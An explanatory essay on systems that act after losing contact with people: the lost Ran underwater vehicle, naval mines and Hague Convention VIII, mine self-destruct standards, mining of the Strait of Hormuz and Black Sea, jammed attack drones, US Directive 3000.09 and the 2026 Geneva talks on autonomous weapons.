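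The University of Gothenburg in Sweden used Ran, an autonomous underwater vehicle, for about ten expeditions over five years. Ran collected the first data from under the Thwaites ice shelf, according to ITGC, an international research programme on Thwaites Glacier. The University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that in 2022 Ran spent 27 days under the neighbouring Dotson Ice Shelf, travelling more than 1,000 kilometres and reaching 17 kilometres into the cavity. Ran could be out of contact for over 24 hours, according to SciTechDaily's *Revolutionary Submarine Mysteriously Disappears Without a Trace*.

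Ran scanned the ice above it with sonar and produced the first detailed maps of a glacier's underside. The maps showed plateaus and hollows where the water had melted the ice unevenly. Satellites can measure how much an ice shelf thins, but they can't detect these shapes.

The team returned in January 2024 to see what had changed, but had repeated only one of the Dotson dives when Ran failed to appear at its meeting point. Searches with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones found nothing. ITGC dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but the university announced it on 31 January in *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024), so it must have happened in January.

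The EAS Newsletter quoted a team member from the University of Houston as saying that more than 40 missions under ice had given them confidence. That record rules out a very high risk of loss but not a moderate one. A vehicle with a 2% chance of loss on each mission would complete 40 in a row 45% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would still do it 13% of the time. Nobody has been able to examine Ran, so its loss hasn't revealed a fault that engineers could fix.

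The university had insured Ran. Insurance lets an owner reasonably accept more risk, because the insurer covers much of the cost of a lost vehicle. It cannot replace the measurements on board or the seasons of research lost while scientists wait for a new vehicle. The payout did not cover the full price of a replacement, so the university also needed a large donation. Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the university had acquired Ran II, built on the HUGIN design of the Norwegian company Kongsberg.

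### Newer methods and a cheaper machine

Researchers have since tried to include more than equipment faults in the calculation. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* (2019) presents a method for Antarctic missions that uses system dynamics to simulate how factors such as a crew's experience and its budget affect each other over time. Fuzzy logic lets the simulation use vague ratings such as "fairly experienced". Chen (2023) reviews this research and proposes methods to help teams make safety decisions for AUVs in harsh waters. These methods cover causes that a fault list leaves out, but they still depend on people to judge how strong each cause is.

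Scientists can also use a machine whose loss would matter less. Inquisitr's *A small robot disappeared under the Antarctic ice for eight months* describes a backpack-sized float that drifted under the Denman and Shackleton ice shelves in East Antarctica. Every five days it measured temperature and salinity from the seabed to the ice, producing about 50 sets of readings in eight months. The readings showed warm water reaching the ice at Denman but not at Shackleton.

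The float had no propeller and drifted with the currents, so it could not have followed a ridge or mapped a chosen strip of ice as Autosub3 and Ran did. But it also didn't need a working rudder or an accurate route home, and when it drifted back into open water it could surface and send its data by satellite.

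## Naval mines: rules for a weapon nobody can call back

A naval mine is an explosive charge that a ship, submarine or aircraft leaves in the water to damage a vessel that sets it off. Like an AUV under an ice shelf, it operates without communication, but it is not meant to be recovered. Whoever lays the mine chooses its location and sometimes how long it stays dangerous. After that, nobody can send commands to a mine without a receiver, even if the war ends.

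### How a contact mine works

An automatic contact mine has a steel case that holds the explosive and enough air to float. A cable tied to an anchor on the seabed holds the mine just below the surface, where a ship's hull will hit it. Many contact mines have soft metal horns. When a hull bends a horn, a glass tube of acid inside it breaks, the acid completes a battery, and the current fires the detonator. Other designs react to the jolt of a collision. The Naval Submarine League describes one of these, a French mine that the US Navy bought in 1909. Horned mines are still in use. Law in Action's *Impossible to Eliminate* (2026) quotes a description of Iran's Maham 1, a 1980s design with five horns and up to 120 kilograms of explosive.

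An "automatic" mine is not under the direct control of whoever laid it, as War on the Rocks explains. Navies have also used mines wired to the shore, where an observer watched for ships and closed a switch. The observer had live control because he could let a neutral ship pass. No one can do this with an automatic contact mine, whose target profile (the sensor features that a weapon treats as a target) is anything that hits it hard enough, including a fishing boat or a ship from the navy that laid it.

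The layer therefore controls a mine almost entirely by choosing where and when to lay it. A mine outside an enemy naval base is likely to meet warships because warships go there. If its cable breaks, the mine can float into a fishing ground and explode just as readily there. Some mines have no anchor. Chatham House notes that the layer typically has no control over these once they are drifting, and that they pose the greatest risk to unintended targets.

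### Drifting mines in the Russo-Japanese War

In May 1904, during Russia's war with Japan, newspapers reported that the Russians at Port Arthur had filled the nearby strait with floating mines. Launches and junks were said to be dropping more at night and in fog. *Some Questions of International Law Arising from the Russo-Japanese War, Pt. V* (Hershey, 1904) reports a claim that the Haimun, a boat chartered by newspapers, passed two mines nearly 100 miles from Port Arthur. In a one-knot current, a mine would take about four days to drift that far.

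Hershey did not think the charges were fully proved, but he saw a strong presumption that the Russians had been careless. Experts feared that ocean currents would carry the mines across the Pacific.

The US Secretary of State accepted that mines were legitimate weapons. In a letter published by the US State Department, he argued that belligerents could use them only with "reasonable control" over where they were effective and how long they stayed destructive. This describes pre-set control well, since a navy can set both limits before it leaves.

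Three years later, governments discussed the matter at a peace conference in The Hague. Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*, a press report from the conference, reports the Chinese delegate's statement that mines had killed hundreds of Chinese fishermen and sailors. China supported a British proposal to abolish floating mines and restrict anchored ones.

### Hague Convention VIII

The conference did not abolish them. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague Convention VIII, came into force in January 1910. Article 1, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, prohibits three things:

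- laying unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them";
- laying anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- using torpedoes that do not become harmless when they miss.

This was an early legal answer to the loss of control, requiring a weapon that nobody can stop to become harmless by itself. Engineers can meet all three requirements without a communication link. A clock can open a valve that floods and sinks a floating mine. In an anchored mine, the pull of the cable can hold a switch closed, so that the firing circuit opens when the cable breaks. A torpedo can flood itself at the end of its run. The rule takes effect only through the design of the weapon, which is a form of indirect control.

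If a floating mine becomes harmless within an hour, a one-knot current can carry it only about one nautical mile while it is dangerous. An hour is still long enough for a retreating fleet to use such mines against its pursuers by dropping them in their path.

It is less clear when the hour begins. Chatham House treats it as starting when the mine enters the water, but the treaty counts from the loss of control and doesn't define control. A captain who stayed nearby and watched a floating mine might claim to control it, even if he couldn't stop it exploding. Governments are still arguing about what counts as control in talks on autonomous weapons.

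### Gaps, reservations and two world wars

The convention's most important gap is that it sets no deadline for an anchored mine to become harmless if its cable holds. Article 3 asks belligerents to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time". They must warn shipowners of any minefield they stop watching, but only as soon as military needs permit. Article 5 requires them to do their utmost to remove their mines after the war.

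Other articles leave governments similar room to avoid the rules. Article 2 forbids mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a government can escape it by claiming a second purpose. Article 6 lets countries with older mines convert them "as soon as possible" and sets no deadline. Under Article 7, the convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it.

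France and Germany also made reservations exempting them from Article 2, and Siam made one exempting it from the one-hour rule. Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that China did not join until 1917. Russia, whose mines had prompted the rules, never joined. Because of Article 7, Russia's absence was enough to stop the convention from formally binding anyone in the First World War. The convention did not formally apply in the Second World War either.

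Governments still appealed to the rules. In September 1914 Italy, then neutral, protested to Austria-Hungary after reports that floating Austrian mines had destroyed several Italian fishing boats. Austria-Hungary had ratified the convention in 1909.

Even if the convention had applied, it would have done little to stop much of the mining in both wars. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 anchored mines between Orkney and Norway, and Article 1 set no limit on their number. From 1939 Germany laid magnetic mines, which detect a ship's steel hull without touching it, but the convention names only contact mines. Levie (1972) concluded in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the two wars had amply demonstrated that the 1907 rules were insufficient.

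It is harder to establish how often navies obeyed Article 1. A mine that breaks loose and sinks harmlessly usually leaves no record, while one that stays live may kill someone and lead to a protest. The known cases therefore probably make compliance look worse than it was.

The convention has had more influence than its formal record suggests. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, calls it the only treaty that directly regulates naval mines. He also lists principles that lawyers have drawn from it and from customary law (rules that bind states through accepted practice). Under these principles, a state must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. It must also give notice of minefields and record their locations.

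### Four ways to end a mine's life

Later rules for land mines are more exact about how a mine should stop working. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II to the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, defines three ways for this to happen automatically.

A self-destructing mine blows itself up, which permanently removes most of the danger but can hurt anyone nearby. Self-neutralization makes the mine inoperable but leaves it in place, as when a valve floods a naval mine. Self-deactivation relies on an essential component running out irreversibly, such as the battery a mine needs to fire. Because nothing has to switch on at the right moment, self-deactivation is a good back-up for a mechanism that might jam.

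In command deactivation, a person sends a signal that switches the mine off. This is the only one of the four that lets people respond to something they didn't foresee, such as an early ceasefire. It needs a working receiver and a signal that can reach it, and an enemy who learned the code could use it too. The Protocol defines remote control but does not require it. (A "remotely-delivered" mine is one that arrives by aircraft, rocket or artillery, and often nobody can control it after it lands.)

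Engineers can also combine a command with a timer. A mine could stay armed as long as it kept receiving a signal, and shut down after an hour without one. This would work like Voyager's command-loss timer, except that when the timer ran out, the mine would become harmless instead of starting a search for a fault. The design would closely fit the wording of the 1907 rule, because the hour would begin when whoever laid the mine lost contact with it.

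### What the figures mean for 10,000 mines

The Protocol requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an aircraft scattered 10,000 mines that only just met this standard, and all of them armed, 1,000 would fail to self-destruct within 30 days and 10 would still work after 120 days.

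| Days after laying | Mines that have not blown up | Mines that still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 120 | 1,000 | 10 |

The back-up has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000 mines that did not self-destruct, so it can fail in no more than 1% of them. Multiplying the 10% and 1% failure rates gives 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, but this is valid only if the two mechanisms fail independently. If a manufacturing fault ruined both mechanisms in 50 of the mines, at least 50 would still work after 120 days, five times the limit of 10.

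Ten is also only an average. If each mine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still working, a field of 10,000 will have more than ten live mines about 42% of the time. The chance that it has none is about 1 in 22,000. The dead mines look the same as the live ones and still contain explosive, so people clearing the field have to treat all 10,000 as dangerous.

Engineers can test mines against these figures. To be 95% sure that no more than 1 in 1,000 mines stays live, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 without a failure. If the two mechanisms are independent, it could test them separately, with about 30 failure-free trials for the 10% limit and 300 for the 1% limit. The 1907 convention required mines to become "harmless" but set no failure rate, so engineers could not calculate how many trials they needed.

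The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are in a marked, protected area that soldiers monitor. In that case, people keep civilians out and clear the mines before leaving, so the mines don't need a timer. For other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages.

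The Protocol excludes anti-ship mines at sea. A navy can therefore lay an anchored mine with no self-destruct timer, and neither the Protocol nor Hague VIII sets a date by which the mine must stop working.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, US officials reported that Iran was mining the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Begins Laying Mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) relayed a report that Iran had laid a few dozen mines, out of a stock of at least 2,000.

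At first, outside analysts thought Iran knew where its mines were. *Iran's Hormuz trap* (Hilotin, 2026) identifies two reported types: the Maham-3, a moored mine with magnetic and acoustic sensors, and the Maham-7, which sits on the seabed. If the mines stayed in place, Iran could guide approved ships between them and clear them quickly after a settlement.

In April US officials gave a different account. They said Iran had laid mines "haphazardly" from small boats and had placed some so that they could drift, according to NDTV's *Iran Unable To Reopen Hormuz As It Lost Track Of Mines*. The Indian Express' *Iran ‘unable to locate’ some mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that they also thought Iran might not have recorded every position. The officials were describing an enemy during negotiations, so their account should be treated with some caution. But Iran was still directing ships to other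 routes because of the mines, even though it had just agreed to reopen the strait.

Iran may also have benefited from the uncertainty. In the US Navy chief's view, the mines were meant to push ships towards Iran's shore, where Iran could control them and collect tolls (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). Iran later claimed to be the only one who knew where the mines were (Kazianis, 2026, *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*).

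Clearing the main routes took four and a half months. In late August, the US commander in the region announced that his forces had finished (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cites an Axios report that only 11 of more than 200 suspicious objects were mines (*Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz*, 2026). If so, searchers examined at least 18 objects for every mine they found, and accurate records could have saved much of that work.

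Neither Hilotin's description nor the US officials' accounts mention a remote off switch. Iran evidently did not use one to open the main route in April, perhaps because the mines had none or because it preferred to keep the threat.

Just Security, an American legal forum, argues that losing track of the mines was itself a violation of Hague VIII. That is difficult to derive from the treaty alone, because Iran (then Persia) signed but never ratified it, and the Maham-3 is not a contact mine. According to War on the Rocks, the rules also cover mines with magnetic or acoustic sensors, but Letts says they do not if read strictly. The argument is stronger under customary law, which includes a duty to record minefields.

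After the August announcement, it was still unclear what was in the water. A week later, Anadolu Agency's *Iran claims new naval mines laid in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran claimed to have laid more mines, while the US military dismissed reports of tankers hitting mines. In November, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that naval experts were sceptical of Iran's daily claims that ships had struck mines. Even a false claim can keep ships away until someone has searched the area. Amended Protocol II covers the equivalent case on land by including a "phoney minefield", which contains no mines, in its definition of a minefield.

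### Loose mines in the Black Sea

Drifting mines have also been a danger in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Countries around the sea had neutralised 161 by October 2026, according to a Romanian defence ministry count reported in BlackSeaNews' *У Чорному морі з початку війни знешкоджено понад 160 хв*. Ukraine neutralised most of them and Romania nine. The Bulgarian navy destroyed six between 2022 and 2024 but found none in Bulgarian waters from 2025 to July 2026, according to Darik News' *Шест мини и три дрона са унищожили българските ВМС* (2026).

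It is often hard to tell who laid a loose mine. In June 2026 the Romanian navy blew one up on a beach near the Bulgarian border. 24 Chasa's *Румъния обезвреди руска мина, изхвърлена на плажа край Вама веке* reports that the ministry identified it as a Russian YaRM but did not give its age. YaRMs are anchored, so it had presumably broken loose. Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet weapons, so a mine's design doesn't show which side used it. Amended Protocol II requires newer land mines to carry their country of origin, date of production and a serial or lot number. Hague VIII has no such rule for naval mines, and even a serial number would identify who laid the mine only if someone had kept the records.

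The explosion on the beach also does not show that the mine's safety switch had failed, because a navy that finds a mine has good reason to destroy it without checking the switch.

The navies now also face other drifting explosives. Darik News reports that some uncrewed boats have lost control and others have been damaged with explosives still on board. In CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war is threatening*, a Romanian captain says his navy was ready for one drifting mine four years ago and is now ready for "tens of drifting drones". Article 1 of the 1907 convention covers mines and torpedoes but probably not these boats. However, a boat that has lost its link and still carries a live charge is as dangerous to a passing ship as a mine that has broken its cable.

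## Attack drones under jamming: a target chosen before the link is cut

The small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine usually have a pilot some kilometres away, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers it into a target by hand. This requires one radio link for the commands and another for the video. If jamming cuts either link, the drone is left carrying a live charge with nobody steering it, much like the loose boats in the Black Sea. Armies have dealt with this partly by protecting the link and partly by having a person choose the target before the link fails.

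### Why the link fails near the target

Whether a jammer's noise drowns out the pilot's commands depends on how far each has travelled, because in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance. For two transmitters of equal power,

jamming ÷ pilot's signal = (distance to the pilot ÷ distance to the jammer)².

If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 1 kilometre from it, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the commands, and at 200 metres from the jammer, 2,500 times as strong. Soldiers tend to put jammers beside whatever they want to protect, so the link is worst in the last seconds of the flight, when the pilot needs it most. Flying low also weakens the link, even without a jammer, because hills and buildings get in the way of the signal.

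Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 300 metres from a vehicle. It will arrive in 15 seconds, and the pilot cannot command the drone unless the link returns before then. Flying home, as the Fire Scout should have done, would abandon the attack and bring a live charge back towards the drone's own side.

### Cable, coordinates and marked targets

A drone can unreel a thin glass fibre behind it that carries commands and pictures, so radio jamming can't cut the link. The pilot stays in control and can still break off the attack at the last moment. But the drone can fly no further than the length of its cable, the reel adds weight, and the fibre can snag or snap.

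A pre-programmed drone needs no pilot after takeoff because it flies to coordinates that people entered beforehand. This suits a fixed target such as a fuel depot or a bridge, but not a moving lorry. A drone that travels 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour takes 18 minutes, and in that time a lorry moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be 9 kilometres from where somebody saw it. Many drones also navigate by satellite positioning, which an enemy can jam.

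With the third method, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone follows that vehicle and steers towards it. In the 15 seconds of the earlier example, the lorry would move only 125 metres, and the software could keep it in view. The pilot's information is only seconds old. But once the link is cut, nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up alongside the lorry or the pilot realises that the target is an ambulance. The software may also lose the vehicle behind smoke and follow a similar one instead.

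This kind of guidance also exists outside Ukraine. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had selected even if the data link failed. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle before it dives on a target. Operators flew these earlier versions by hand for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive.

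In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own camera, and detonate on impact. If that is accurate, a person may have chosen a group of parked aircraft and the software may have selected which one to hit.

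### What is known about use and accuracy

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in this war, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That figure covers drones of every kind, including those that pilots steer all the way to the target, so it doesn't measure how well any targeting software works.

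Most evidence about particular weapons comes from people with an interest in how others see those weapons. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition that can operate where radio control is impossible. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has good reason to study the V2U closely, but also to stress how dangerous it is. Wreckage can show which sensors and computers a drone carries, but not which functions its users had switched on.

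A similar dispute concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's second civil war. After a 2021 United Nations report described attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between the operator and the weapon, some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs its precision strikes.

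Manufacturers may have reasons to claim either more autonomy or less. Just Security warns that defence contractors will often use whatever description wins contracts. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack, a larger human role than the marketing suggests. Both statements come from the company, and neither establishes what happens when jamming cuts the operator off.

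None of these accounts includes a hit rate, and even a published one could mislead. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and loses 40 before the pilots can mark a target. Of the 60 that follow a marked vehicle, 42 hit something. The maker can truthfully advertise a 70% success rate, although only 42 of the 100 drones launched hit anything. Both figures include any hits on something other than the marked vehicle. A fair test would compare drones with and without the software against similar targets under similar jamming, and count hits on the wrong target separately.

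### Harpy and the choice of a target profile

A pilot who marks a vehicle has seen it, but an operator can instead choose a target profile and an area, and leave the weapon to find an object that fits. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, flies to an area, searches for enemy radar emissions and dives on a radar it detects. Jamming its link to the operator makes no difference, because the Harpy doesn't need the operator after launch.

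An anti-radar weapon's target profile is far narrower than a contact mine's, since few things in an area emit like a military radar. But the profile describes only a signal, which doesn't reveal whether soldiers have moved the radar next to a school. The person who launched the weapon may not have known which radar it would attack, when it would attack, or who would be nearby.

Many targets are harder to recognise than a radar. Suppose a weapon searches 20 square kilometres for military lorries, that the area contains five civilian lorries per square kilometre, and that the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a military one. If it examines all 100, the chance that it wrongly identifies at least one is

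1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

In half the area, with 50 lorries, the chance is about 40%. A drone that has lost sight of a marked lorry and sees five others nearby has about a 5% chance of making such a mistake. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but if the software consistently misreads one model of lorry, every lorry of that model is in danger.

The area and length of the search therefore matter as much as the target profile. A longer search also gives more vehicles time to drive into the area after someone has approved the attack. Governments are debating in Geneva whether limits like these amount to enough human control, morally and legally.

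### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced the 2012 version that Firlej and Taeihagh used as a basis for part of their typology. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

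| Class | What the operator chooses | Example | Senior review before development and fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A particular target or group | A drone that follows a marked vehicle | Not required |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | When to activate it and whether to stop it | A ship's air-defence system in an automatic mode | Not required for certain defensive uses against equipment |
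| Autonomous, unsupervised | When to activate it, and within what limits | A weapon like Harpy | Required, unless the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic and aimed at equipment |

A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of target, such as one model of tank. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. He led the group that drafted the 2012 version. Marked vehicles meet the definition, but target profiles don't, because a profile describes a type.

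The line is less clear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends to attack a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If each tank can travel at 30 kilometres per hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its old position, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that searches the whole circle for tanks is selecting targets by profile and area, even though a person first chose a particular group.

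Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if soldiers' tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at one ship in an empty sea, but closer to autonomous in a busy strait.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that a number of news reports have said it does. Just Security reads the Pentagon's directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Both can be true because the directive gives no general permission but lets senior officials approve individual weapons. The directive excludes mines, so it adds no limit to the 1907 rules for anchored mines.

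### The lost-communications rule

The 2012 directive contained a rule for jamming, which Lawfare reproduces. Engineers had to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications failed or became degraded, the weapons would not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone whose pilot had marked a tank could finish its attack on that tank after losing the link, but it could not choose another if the tank got away.

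This sentence is not in the 2023 directive. Scharre doesn't mention its removal in his notes on the main changes. Perhaps the drafters thought it redundant. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to look for new targets after losing contact with its pilot has such a mode, so it needs the review. The rule was part of the 2012 list of weapons eligible for ordinary approval, so a drone designed to break it would presumably have needed senior review then too.

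The definitions therefore seem to preserve most of the deleted rule's effect, but the directive no longer contains an explicit instruction to consider what each drone does when its link fails. The definition depends on what people *intend* the weapon to do. If a drone loses its marked tank under jamming and its software wrongly switches to a tractor, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. Designers must then rely on the directive's general rules on failure, which do list jamming as a possible cause. The 2012 version required the department's tests to ensure that a weapon was robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the tests must now provide "sufficient confidence" that it is.

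Neither version applied the lost-communications rule to weapons classed as autonomous. These weapons normally select targets that no person has seen, with or without a link. The senior review, the law of war and the limits on each mission restrain them. The 2023 directive keeps the 2012 clause that requires a weapon to break off or request input if it can't finish in the time its commander intended, and adds a similar limit on area. Scharre concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and area. But the directive sets no maximum, so a commander who intended a weapon to search 300 square kilometres for six hours could set its limits to match.

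Jamming raises a different problem for operator-supervised weapons, because supervision usually needs a link. The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 let these weapons skip senior review when they defended a place or vehicle with people in it. Those people could reach the weapon and shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons elsewhere on a network and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. If jamming isolates one of these, nobody may be near enough to stop it.

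Under a strict reading, the definitions cover this case. A supervised weapon must let operators intervene even when it fails, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. Without a link, the weapon can meet that requirement only by stopping itself when it loses contact. The directive never states this, although one sentence would have been enough, as it was in the 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons.

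### How much the review restrains

The senior review requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three, two of them the same, to approve it before it is fielded. They check its legality, its testing and its effects on people and objects that aren't targets. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre points out that any one of the approving officials can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording named them jointly.

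Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver and the directive's central requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate" or specifies who decides. The US government has defended the phrase as deliberately flexible, arguing that different weapons and settings call for different levels of judgment. The flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's air defences and a small drone, but it makes violations hard to prove.

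It is also unclear how often officials have used the review. In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. An absence of reviews could mean that the United States was developing no autonomous weapons of the relevant kind, or that it had classified them as something else.

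Congress has since required the department to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. The department must also tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, so they could learn of a change before the public does.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. By early December there was no public report that the department had issued the new version. The 2023 text, which lacks the lost-communications sentence, therefore appears to remain in force,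 and it isn't known whether the update will restore that sentence.

The memorandum indicates some of what the update should contain. Weapons must respect the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum also places accountability for AI within that chain rather than with outside regulators. AI systems must also be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". No one can do either with a drone whose link is jammed. The new directive will have to make an exception for such a weapon, interpret "controllable" loosely, or require the weapon to stop when it loses contact.

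Human Rights Watch found that the 2023 revision had deleted several references to "control", and an official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The memorandum brings back the concept in a form close to live control. It also separately requires "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. This requirement is closer to control in advance, and a jammed weapon could meet it.

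Targeting doctrine, which the US military revised in April 2026, guides the staff who choose and check targets, while the directive governs what a weapon may do and who approves it. The doctrine has long distinguished deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up during an operation. Coordinates entered before takeoff fit the first category, and a vehicle that a pilot marks in flight fits the second. A target profile is harder to classify, because people approve a description before anyone has found the object.

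### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a one-page memo of 30 November sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

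In October it was still only a concept, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create a command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. The Army has already issued its own instructions to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" and several kinds of uncrewed vehicle by fiscal year 2028. Any of these weapons that can select targets without an operator will need senior approval twice before then, unless an exemption or a waiver covers it.

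## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons: whether control set in advance counts as human control

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the United States. In Geneva, governments have spent more than a decade discussing international rules for autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They disagree about whether choosing a weapon's targets and limits before activation counts as human control if nobody can change them afterwards. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked in 2025 whether people could sometimes exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects a target.

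### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. They gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The instrument's legal force is still undecided. The Turkish channel Anews reports that the experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol.

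The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Most governments wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Days earlier, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

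Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", Anews reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Campaigners have suggested moving the talks to the Assembly, where countries can decide by vote, though the countries that build the most advanced weapons might refuse to join any resulting treaty.

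### What the experts agreed

The expert group had adopted its report to the conference by consensus in September, after three years of work. On the evening of 4 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock so that the group could officially finish on time, and the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. In a United Nations transcript from that last evening, in den Bosch explains that people who pick out a particular formation themselves have chosen a specific group, but if they choose only a category and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon is still autonomous. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, but based on what people intend a weapon to do. Because the Geneva definition depends on capability, a drone that can look for new targets after losing its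 link could meet it even if its pilots always mark a vehicle first.

The wording on human control changed several times. *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, December 2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the following July the phrase was "human judgment and control", and in the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment". Israel supported the new order because the earlier one could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only the judgment, someone might argue that a machine could supply the control.

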